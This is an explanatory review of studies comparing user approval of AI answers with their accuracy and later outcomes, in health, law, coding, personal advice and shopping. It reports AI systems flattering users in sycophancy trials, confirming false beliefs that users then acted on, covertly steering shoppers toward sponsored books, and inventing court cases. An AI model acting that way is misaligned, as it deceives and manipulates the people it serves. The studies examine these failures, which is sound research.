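Shekar and colleagues took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answer them. Four physicians rated 56% of the answers as highly accurate and the other 44% as less so. In one experiment, 96 members of the public read a selection of answers without knowing the source and judged whether each was valid. They accepted 95% of the high-accuracy answers, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of those written by doctors. At these rates, 42% of the GPT-3 answers they approved would be wrong by the physicians' ratings. A reader who believed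 every GPT-3 answer would have been wrong 44% of the time, so lay approval was almost no help in identifying accurate answers.

The 42% probably overstates the share of plainly wrong advice, because an answer went into the low-accuracy group if most of the physicians marked it "maybe" or worse. Three of the four physicians were also in the group that knew the answers came from an AI, and that group rated them lower. GPT-3 is also very old by the standards of 2026. The closeness of the two approval rates is the more durable finding, because it doesn't depend on how often the model erred.

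Denecke and Gabarron (2026) got a more encouraging result in *But it sounded confident*. In August 2025 they showed 115 adults, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot. The exchanges covered five health problems, each with two accurate replies and one inaccurate reply. Participants agreed that the advice was accurate in 75% of ratings of accurate replies (865 of 1,150) and 23% of ratings of inaccurate ones (130 of 575). Inaccurate replies therefore received 13% of all approvals, although they made up a third of the replies.

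| Health problem | Approval of accurate replies | Approval of the inaccurate reply | Approved-but-wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with visual disturbance | 74.8% | 35.7% | 19.2% |
| Chest pain | 83.0% | 27.0% | 14.0% |
| Rash | 75.7% | 21.7% | 12.6% |
| Child with high fever | 68.3% | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| Heartburn | 74.3% | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| All five | 75.2% | 22.6% | 13.1% |

The table shows why an audit should report results by topic and stakes. The share of well-rated answers that later prove wrong is twice as high for chest pain, which can be an emergency, as for heartburn, and the 13.1% average doesn't show that difference. But the table includes only one inaccurate reply per problem, so the gap may come from the wording of those particular replies. A real audit would need dozens of inaccurate replies per topic.

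Neither the 13% nor the 42% would carry over to a real product, because the proportion of wrong answers differs. If 15% of the replies in Denecke and Gabarron's survey had been wrong, and the approval rates for right and wrong replies had stayed the same, 5% of the approved replies would have been wrong. Their participants may have had an easier task than most users, because an AI tool wrote the inaccurate replies on request, and the mistakes a model makes when asked for an accurate answer may be harder to spot. The researchers decided which replies were accurate without asking a clinician.

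More recent models make fewer obvious errors. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) put 30 health questions from Reddit to three models from 2025: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated every answer without knowing which model had written it. The physicians reported an invented fact in only one of their 450 judgements. They still saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and least harmful, while the laypeople rated all three models about equally well. The ChatGPT answers that physicians found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.

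We cannot calculate the share of well-rated answers that were wrong from this study, because the laypeople rated trustworthiness and clarity but not accuracy. If errors were as rare as the invented facts, that share would be small however laypeople rated the answers. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of many such comparisons, likewise reports that clinicians generally found occasional inaccuracies but no major harmful errors. Lay ratings remain a concern for training and choosing between models, because they would have given a developer little reason to prefer the model that physicians considered safest.

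### Programming and general knowledge

Kabir and colleagues also tested whether programmers could spot the errors in ChatGPT's answers. They gave 12 programmers, most of them students, up to eight Stack Overflow questions, each with ChatGPT's answer and a human one. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight incorrectly. Participants had 20 minutes in all and could run code and search the web, but they could not look up the same question. They failed to recognise ChatGPT's wrong answers 39% of the time. They preferred the human answer in 65% of comparisons. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time.

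That 77% is the approved-but-wrong share for this experiment, and it is a poor guide to the share in other settings. It comes from roughly 20 choices, on a set of questions where most of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. The same programmers might have done better on the full sample of 517 questions, where 52% of the answers contained an error. The experiment also used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, though the participants' explanations are less dated. Seven of the 12 said that the logical, comprehensive and readable presentation had led them to believe a wrong answer.

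The share has no clear meaning for the many conversations that involve no factual claims. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a fact-check of 50 conversations in which users had chosen between responses. Most concerned recommendations, feelings or opinions, and only 12 responses made factual claims. Nine of those contained at least one error, usually a plausible one, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, questioned the model until it made something up. Twelve responses are far too few to estimate a rate, but the fact-check suggests that an audit should first separate answers that can be wrong from those that are matters of taste.

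### Legal answers and invented court cases

Error rates are available for legal research tools, but there is hardly any matching data on how often users approve the answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that these tools gave answers with fabricated or false content between 17% and 33% of the time. The tools look up documents before they respond, which is supposed to prevent fabrication. The share of approved answers that are wrong would match those figures only if lawyers approved right and wrong answers equally often.

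Court filings offer a different kind of evidence, because a lawyer who files a brief has approved its contents more firmly than a user who clicks thumbs-up, and an opponent and a judge then check it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, two lawyers had used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court challenged the citations, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The case also shows that an assistant that made an error is a poor source of confirmation for auditors.

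Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions of this sort, *AI Hallucination Cases*. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the count at 712, about 90% of them from that year. The list had 1,455 entries by 17 May 2026 and, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill (2026), 2,184 by 10 October. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

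The count tripled in under ten months, but nobody can convert it into the share of approved answers that were wrong, because nobody knows how many filings AI tools helped to write. The count would rise if people used AI more, but also if judges became more suspicious or the search for cases became more thorough. Charlotin's list generally includes only decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and leaves out mere allegations. It also misses fabrications that no one noticed or that a party withdrew before the judge wrote about them. The list does show that people with professional reputations at stake have approved false answers many hundreds of times, and that some of the errors surfaced only after the answers had been used.

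An invented case is also among the easiest legal errors to catch, because a free lookup tool will show that it doesn't exist. Hicks, who writes for Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, notes that it takes a careful reader to notice when a real case doesn't support the point it is cited for. Checking whether a later court has overturned a decision requires a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier rulings. If a brief needlessly concedes a point, only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice, and a tally of fabricated citations will not include the mistake.

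## What happens after people act on an assistant's advice

An audit can show whether an answer that raters approved was right, but not whether the user benefited from it, because people ignore sound advice, misapply it, or do well for unrelated reasons. Several recent studies have followed users beyond the conversation, either by contacting them again some weeks later or by measuring a decision they made immediately afterward. Most of these studies randomly assigned people to different assistants or to none, which separates the effect of the advice from differences between people who take it and people who don't.

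### Two to three weeks after one conversation

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run in July 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. The researchers recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population, and each spent 20 minutes talking with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a personal problem with health, work or relationships, and a ninth, the control group, discussed a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later and said whether they had followed any advice from the conversation and whether it had made them feel better. They also repeated the questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety and general well-being that they had completed at the start.

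Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, who also had advice to follow because GPT-4o offers suggestions in almost any conversation. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones. Those who described their problem as very severe followed it least often, at 62%. Telling the assistant to be especially careful or to give concrete steps did not reliably change how many people followed its advice, but giving it personal details about the user raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%.

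Right after the conversation, participants had rated how concrete, safe, valuable and surprising the advice was, and whether they intended to follow it. Stated intention was by far the best predictor of whether they later reported following it. Participants were also somewhat more likely to follow surprising advice. Ratings of concreteness, safety and value did not improve the prediction. Luettgau and colleagues analysed the ratings together, so users who find advice valuable may still be more likely to follow it because they have a stronger intention to do so. Even so, a developer who wants to know which answers users will act on would learn more by asking users whether they intend to follow the advice than by asking them to rate its quality.

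Acting on the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over the control, a conversation about a hobby. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group. By the follow-up, this difference had disappeared and well-being in both groups was roughly back to where it had started. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group had moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety, and there was no sign that personal advice made this more or less likely.

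Three weeks is a short time to judge career advice, and each participant had only one conversation. The trial also provides little evidence about the effects of bad advice, because a second model screened every reply for harm and had the assistant rewrite those it flagged. In a later review, the researchers judged that only 0.09% of replies might have been harmful. The trial does show that most people act on ordinary, reasonably safe advice, and that their ratings on the day are a poor predictor of whether it will help them.

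### Why people who follow advice look better off

The same trial shows that a later rating can easily make an assistant look better than it is. At the follow-up, people who had followed the advice were more likely to say that it had made them feel better, and their well-being had improved more, but the control group is needed to interpret these results.

| Measured at the follow-up | Personal advice | Hobby conversation |
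|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Followers' rating of the benefit, minus non-followers' (5-point scale) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Followers' gain in well-being score, minus non-followers' | 0.11 | 0.17 |

A developer who messages users three weeks later and has no control group sees only the middle column, where following the assistant's advice on a serious personal problem appears to produce a gain of a full point out of five. The last column shows the same gain from following a tip about a hobby.

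Several things could explain the gap. Following any advice might do people good. People who want to please the researchers may report both that they followed the advice and that it helped. Part of the gap probably comes from the question itself, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?", because people who followed none are unlikely to answer it positively. Luettgau and colleagues also suggest that motivated people may be more likely both to follow advice and to improve.

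Motivation alone could make advice look effective. Suppose half of an assistant's users are determined to change something in their lives, and 90% of them follow its advice, compared with 60% of the rest. Three weeks later, the determined users rate their experience 5 and the others rate it 3, but the advice has made no difference to anyone. Followers give an average rating of 4.2 and non-followers 3.4, so a developer comparing the two would wrongly credit the assistant with the 0.8-point difference. If these ratings were then used in training, the reward for each response would depend largely on who had asked the question.

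Comparisons over time have the same weakness. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an assistant about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's assistant had access to earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a survey the user had filled in, and a third's had no information about the user. Participants changed their views of the assistant's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it. Most of that change also occurred in the third group, so the researchers attributed it to repeated use. A developer who switched on the memory feature and only compared ratings before and after could have wrongly credited the feature for the change.

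To measure the effect of advice, researchers can randomise who gets it and compare whole groups, including the people who ignored it. Chen, Li and colleagues did this in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. They offered a randomly chosen half of certain doctors' patients free access to a medical chatbot before the appointment. Only 17% of those offered access used it. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because users were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital, and such patients may need different treatment anyway.

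Chen and colleagues compared all the patients who were offered the chatbot with all those who were not. Among those offered it, the share who left with a prescription was 4.6 percentage points lower, against a baseline of 87%, and the share who had a diagnostic test was 2.7 points higher, against a baseline of 23%. If the offer made no difference to patients who never opened the chatbot, the whole effect must have come from the 17% who did. Dividing by 0.17 gives a fall of 27 points in prescriptions and a rise of 16 points in tests for those users. These larger figures apply only to the kind of patient who uses the chatbot when offered it.

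The changes matched the slant of the chatbot's advice. The chatbot attached a warning to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended tests without reservation 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of legal liability, since a drug recommendation that goes wrong exposes them to more risk than an unnecessary test. A patient who read one such reply would probably have found it sensibly cautious. Detecting the slant requires many replies, and measuring its effects requires the hospital's records.

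Even with a sound comparison, it is hard to tell whether the patients benefited. China's overuse of antibiotics is well known, but some of the missing prescriptions may have been needed. Patients with access to the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. That result is borderline statistically significant, and it could mean either that they were healthier or that they were less willing to come back. They were also less satisfied with the visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's instructions, although the surveys were small and some of these estimates are imprecise. A developer who wanted to reward the chatbot for its effects would first have to decide whether a visit without a prescription counts as a success.

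### Advice that takes the user's side

Ratings and consequences are probably most likely to diverge when advice is flattering, and experiments on flattering advice have measured both. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested how often responses from 11 widely used models supported the user. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where readers had blamed the person asking, an average of 51% of the models' responses described that person as not at fault.

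They then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with an assistant that either took their side or did not. Those with the sycophantic assistant were surer that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the assistant's responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In the other experiment, participants read about an invented quarrel and a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger, and they again rated the sycophantic response 9% higher in quality. The sycophantic assistant mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, which may partly explain the effects.

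Participants reported these intentions minutes after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. Nor did anyone check whether an apology would have been right in each real quarrel, since the researchers heard only one side. Still, quality ratings and willingness to make amends moved in opposite directions when only the assistant's attitude changed.

A longer trial, lasting three weeks, found the same opposition. For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,364 Americans. They asked most participants to hold 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, assigning each person to one version. A fourth group used no assistant and only completed surveys at the start and end. The suggested topics involved questionable choices,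 such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support is most likely to do harm in such cases.

After each session, users of the sycophantic assistant felt more understood than users of the neutral assistant, rated the conversation as more helpful, felt better and more strongly intended to act on the advice. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations. However, they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people than users of the neutral assistant were, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends and family.

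The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had preregistered it as an exploratory measure. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ on several outcomes the researchers had expected to change, including intellectual humility and feeling understood by other people. Users of the sycophantic assistant spent as much time with others as before, and their general mood was no worse. The trial is therefore weak evidence that three weeks of flattery does serious harm. It is better evidence that an assistant can earn higher ratings without helping its users more, since the sycophantic assistant scored consistently higher over 12 sessions while its users showed no measured benefit outside the conversations and slightly lower satisfaction.

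Letting users compare assistants didn't help either. In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without labels, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version. They tended to say that it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice, but a preference pair would record only which version they chose.

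People can also rate advice highly when it has no effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The analysis covers 572 people, including those who gave advice.

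Participants rated ChatGPT about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human advisers on trustworthiness, rationality, persuasiveness and quality, a very large gap for an experiment of this kind. ChatGPT also wrote about eight times as many words and endorsed the participant's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could have been due to chance.

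One reason is that the two kinds of adviser recommended similar amounts. The sums ChatGPT named averaged £36.70, compared with £35.90 for the human advisers. When asked directly, outside a conversation, the model gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but with a real person it adjusted to what that person seemed to want. Because the advice was nearly the same, the participants' ratings reflected how it came across. The study was too small to rule out an effect of a few pounds in either direction. The comparison is also flawed because only 64% of the people talking to a human believed that they were.

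Another objection from Maier and colleagues applies to the study by Cheng's group. The study's human baseline came largely from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative, so it may exaggerate how much more sycophantic models are than people. Maier and colleagues still found the models more sycophantic in their own matched comparison. The objection doesn't apply to the experiments by Cheng's group, which compared one assistant with another.

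### Ratings from users who come back and report

These experiments all gave people an assistant and a task, whereas Anthropic's records of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings show what users do of their own accord. Sharma and colleagues used a model to flag Claude conversations in which the assistant might encourage a false belief, make a moral judgement for the user, or take over a personal decision, for example by scripting a message to a partner.

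Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe encouragement of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations. Moderate cases were more frequent, and their frequency varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

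The researchers then examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. They checked whether the mix of subjects explained this, but found the same pattern within each subject.

In a few conversations, users appeared to have already acted on the assistant's advice or adopted a false belief it had confirmed. The share of thumbs-up ratings fell well below average when users had sent a message the assistant drafted or acted on its moral verdict, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. Some of the users with false beliefs had ended relationships, filed documents or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of them still believed what the assistant had confirmed.

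The drop in ratings for regretted actions is weak evidence because the model identified these cases partly from expressions of regret, and a user who has just written that the assistant made them do something stupid is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The exception for false beliefs is harder to dismiss and matters more for anyone who hopes to fix ratings by collecting them later. A delay helps only if the user has found out by then that something went wrong, and a person who still thinks a colleague is spying on them will still rate the assistant highly three weeks later.

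These data have other limits. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a whole conversation, not to the reply that caused the trouble, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a better reply. Anthropic adds in its summary of the work that people tend to give ratings when a conversation was notably good or bad. The pattern is an association in a self-selected group, though it agrees with the experiments on sycophancy, which had no such selection.

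Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model passes these preferences on to an assistant. They wrote 360 conversations that ended with a tempting request, such as asking the assistant to confirm a suspicion or make a decision for the user. They drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and another model labelled whether each reply gave in to the request. They then used a reward model of the kind used to train Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and selected the highest-scoring reply from a growing number of candidates. Selecting from more candidates imitates stronger training on the reward model's scores. If the reward model had favoured such replies as users did, the proportion of selected replies that gave in would have risen with the number of candidates.

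It barely changed in either direction. The reward model was therefore better than raw thumbs ratings, which would have pushed the assistant towards such replies, but it didn't steer the assistant away from them. The invented conversations don't represent ordinary use, and the labels were noisy, sometimes differing between replies that seemed alike.

Some of the labels are also debatable. In one example, a user who had a report due at five and hadn't eaten by one in the afternoon begged the assistant to just decide what to do next. The reward model gave 0.838 to a reply that ordered the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes, and −0.139 to a reply that gave much the same advice but left the choice open. The researchers count the first reply as worse, but many tired and hungry people would prefer it, as the reward model did.

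### Decisions that can be scored

When advice has a measurable result, researchers can test whether people do better with an assistant than without one. Medicine is a clear case because doctors can agree beforehand on the right course of action. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten short cases and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of these cases. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

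The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full case without a user. They mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, and these participants named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. Compared with them, people in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time, while participants did so about 43% of the time, with or without a model's help.

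The loss happened partly because many users left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. Users also often failed to pick out the right condition when a model had named it. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were correct, and users lacked the knowledge to choose among them. Small differences in wording could also change the advice greatly. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in similar terms, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

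Expert ratings of the models' stand-alone answers would have missed most of this, because those answers were good. The two cheaper tests that Bean and colleagues tried would have missed most of it too. Scores on medical exam questions had almost no relation to how well people did with the same model. Simulated patients, played by language models, did better than the real participants and gave only a weak indication of where real people would go wrong.

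The participants were imagining symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or consider the answer more carefully. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. A test of the model alone cannot show how much that has changed.

The results of business advice can be measured in money, though this measure is much noisier. In a five-month field experiment, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya access to an assistant built on GPT-4, then compared revenue and profits. A later summary from Harvard Business School's AI Institute gives the number of owners as over 300, so the results may rest on fewer businesses than the early version suggests. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative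 Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect.

Otis and colleagues found that the average combined two opposite effects. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained just over 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be about 3.5%, which is hard to detect amid the ordinary ups and downs of small businesses. The researchers found from the conversations that both groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference in results came from which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out.

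That finding makes it hard to assign a single outcome score to a response. The same pricing advice could bring one owner a 15% gain and another an 8% loss. A rater can't tell which owner is asking, and an assistant trained on average results would learn that the advice is roughly neutral. The estimates come from splitting the sample, so each is less certain than a result for the whole group would be, but they are still a reason to record who received the advice as well as how things turned out.

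Buying something produces a result within minutes, but even a real choice can fail to reveal a problem, as Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) show in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one to receive from a large catalogue. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a shopping assistant built on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, and in three of the five versions they told the assistant to steer people towards those books.

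| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting the promotion | Change in share keeping the book, once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
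| Chat, assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Participants rated the overall experience higher with every chat version than with the search page, including the versions that worked for a sponsor. But they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to say they would read it. An immediate satisfaction score would have ranked the assistant that was steering them above the search page.

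Salvi and colleagues also let each person swap the book for one dollar, to test whether they valued it. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the versions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the versions that used persuasion, but most people who had kept the book stuck with their choice.

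People valued the promoted books as much as others valued the ones they had found for themselves, but this is weak evidence that the persuasion did little damage. The design made that result likely because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average than the rest, whereas a real seller has reasons to promote whatever brings the most profit. People also chose between the book and the dollar before they had read any of the book, so their choice measured what they expected of it.

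## Code and plans whose flaws appear after they are accepted

Programmers keep better records of outcomes than shoppers or patients do. Most teams store code in a version-control system such as Git, which logs the author, date and altered lines of every change. A proposed change, called a pull request, stays separate from the main code until someone merges it, so the log also records when the team accepted it. If the change is faulty, the repair goes into the same log, either as a fix or as a revert, which undoes the change. Researchers can therefore trace what happened to an accepted change without relying on users to report back.

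### Five checks, from seconds to years

A person who rates code after only reading it does so before any of the following checks.

| Check | Usual delay | Flaws that can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | Seconds | Wrong results, and failures on inputs nobody tried |
| Its tests pass | Minutes | Anything the tests don't cover |
| A reviewer merges it | Hours or days | Faults that depend on real data or on files the reviewer didn't open |
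| It survives without a revert or a fix | Weeks or months | Faults in rarely used code, and faults that people work around |
| It stays secure and easy to change | Months or years | Weaknesses that nobody has yet looked for |

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) studied how models repair flawed answers. They had a model damage sound answers in four ways, one of which was to remove an essential detail and smooth over the gap. In their example, the original answer clears out old accounts with the database command `DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive'`. The damaged answer gives `DELETE FROM users`, which deletes every account.

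Suppose a database holds 10,000 accounts, 1,200 of them inactive, and a user asks an assistant to clear out the old ones. The assistant writes a short, valid command that deletes all 10,000 because it lacks a condition limiting it to inactive accounts. Anyone fluent in the database language will spot the missing condition at once, but a rater who would have had to ask for the command may see nothing wrong with it.

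The command runs without an error, and the database reports 10,000 deleted rows. The next morning, 8,800 active customers cannot log in. Last night's backup restores their accounts but not those of people who signed up after it was made. A test that creates an inactive account, runs the command and confirms that the account is gone will pass. The test would catch the fault only if it also created an active account and checked that it was still there. If the team then abandons the script without deleting it, the faulty line stays in the code for years, and a study that counts surviving lines will record it as a success.

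Other kinds of damage appear sooner. In another example, the answer names the wrong code library for handling tables, which would cause an error the first time the program tried to build one. In a third, a reversed condition lets an installation proceed only if the user is not an administrator, so the program runs without error until an administrator tries it.

### Code that passes its tests

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, compared automatic tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A program grades each proposed change, or patch, by running tests. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 of the problems. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches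 that the projects had already merged. They did not know who or what had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions are inconsistent. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. This correction narrowed the average gap between the test pass rate and the merge rate from 35 percentage points to 24. Even with the correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

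Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which is mainly a problem for the next programmer who has to change them. So the half that maintainers rejected shouldn't be taken as the share that would have failed for users. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects better instructions would remove many of the objections. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally have.

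OpenAI has pointed out that tests written to confirm one particular change may also reject other valid solutions. This seems to have mattered little here, since METR had maintainers look at failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

The models in METR's study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models do better on FrontierCode, a stricter benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Each project's maintainers wrote its tasks and grading criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grade combines hidden tests with these criteria, and that a patch scores zero if it fails any essential criterion. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that the company's previous Opus model scored about 10% on the hardest tasks and Claude Fable 5 about 30%.

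Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, is harder than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. The same models had scored 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. These scores are average marks, not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge, so they can't be compared with METR's figures. But the strongest models still lose more than half the marks when graders look for things the request left unstated. A typical mistake is fixing a bug in one part of the code but leaving the same bug in a neighbouring part.

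Maintainers also miss flaws. While checking its tasks, Cognition found a security vulnerability in code that a project had already accepted from a human contributor. It wrote its own reference solutions for 80% of the tasks instead of reusing the merged ones.

### Fixes and reverts after the merge

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed changes that five coding agents contributed to popular open-source projects between December 2024 and July 2025. For 22.9% of the merged changes, a later fix touched at least one of the same files within 30 days. The figure dropped to 4.5% when human annotators and a language model judged whether each fix repaired the earlier change, so an automatic count of later fixes would have overstated the share of flawed changes about fivefold.

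That 4.5% is roughly the share of merged agent code that was approved but wrong. It is probably a low estimate, because it counts only faults that somebody noticed and repaired within a month through a separate pull request. In the period with data on both groups, the figures were 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes arrived in the first week.

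When merged, changes that later needed a fix looked almost the same as those that did not. The main exception was that, within a project, changes built up over many separate edits needed fixing more often. A human reviewer might have noticed more, but the paper cites earlier work in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

The agents rank quite differently when compared by reverts. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) searched the same collection of pull requests for reverts within 90 days.

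| Author of the merged change | Reverted within 90 days (Kraishan) | Repaired by a verified fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| Humans | 11.5% | 2.3% |

Codex has the lowest revert rate and the highest fix rate, so a developer choosing between agents would reach opposite conclusions about it from these two columns, and neither is clearly the better measure. Its users may prefer to repair a faulty change instead of undoing it, or they may give it different work, since nobody assigned tasks to agents at random. Kraishan's method may also make the comparison less reliable. Kraishan searched for revert messages on commits to the file that each change had altered most, and such a commit may have undone somebody else's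 work. The fix rates for Claude Code and Cursor rest on only 63 and 153 changes.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026, a period that includes more recent agents. Later edits replaced or removed agents' lines at about the same overall rate as human lines. The estimate was 11% higher for agents, but the data were compatible with anything from 15% lower to 45% higher. However, corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, affected agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. The difference in corrective changes tended to be larger in projects that merged more code without review.

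A line's survival depends on more than its quality, because people rewrite good lines to add features and leave bad lines alone when nobody uses them. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) also showed how much survival results depend on the method. They ran 88 versions of a survival analysis on 854,139 lines that projects had merged by August 2025. Code from developer-supervised agents, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in nearly every version that showed a difference.

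The results for Devin, which works more independently, were unstable. When the researchers treated each line as separate evidence, 15 of 22 versions of the analysis showed that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But lines in the same project often change together. When the researchers accounted for this, only 3 versions showed the difference, no more than chance would produce.

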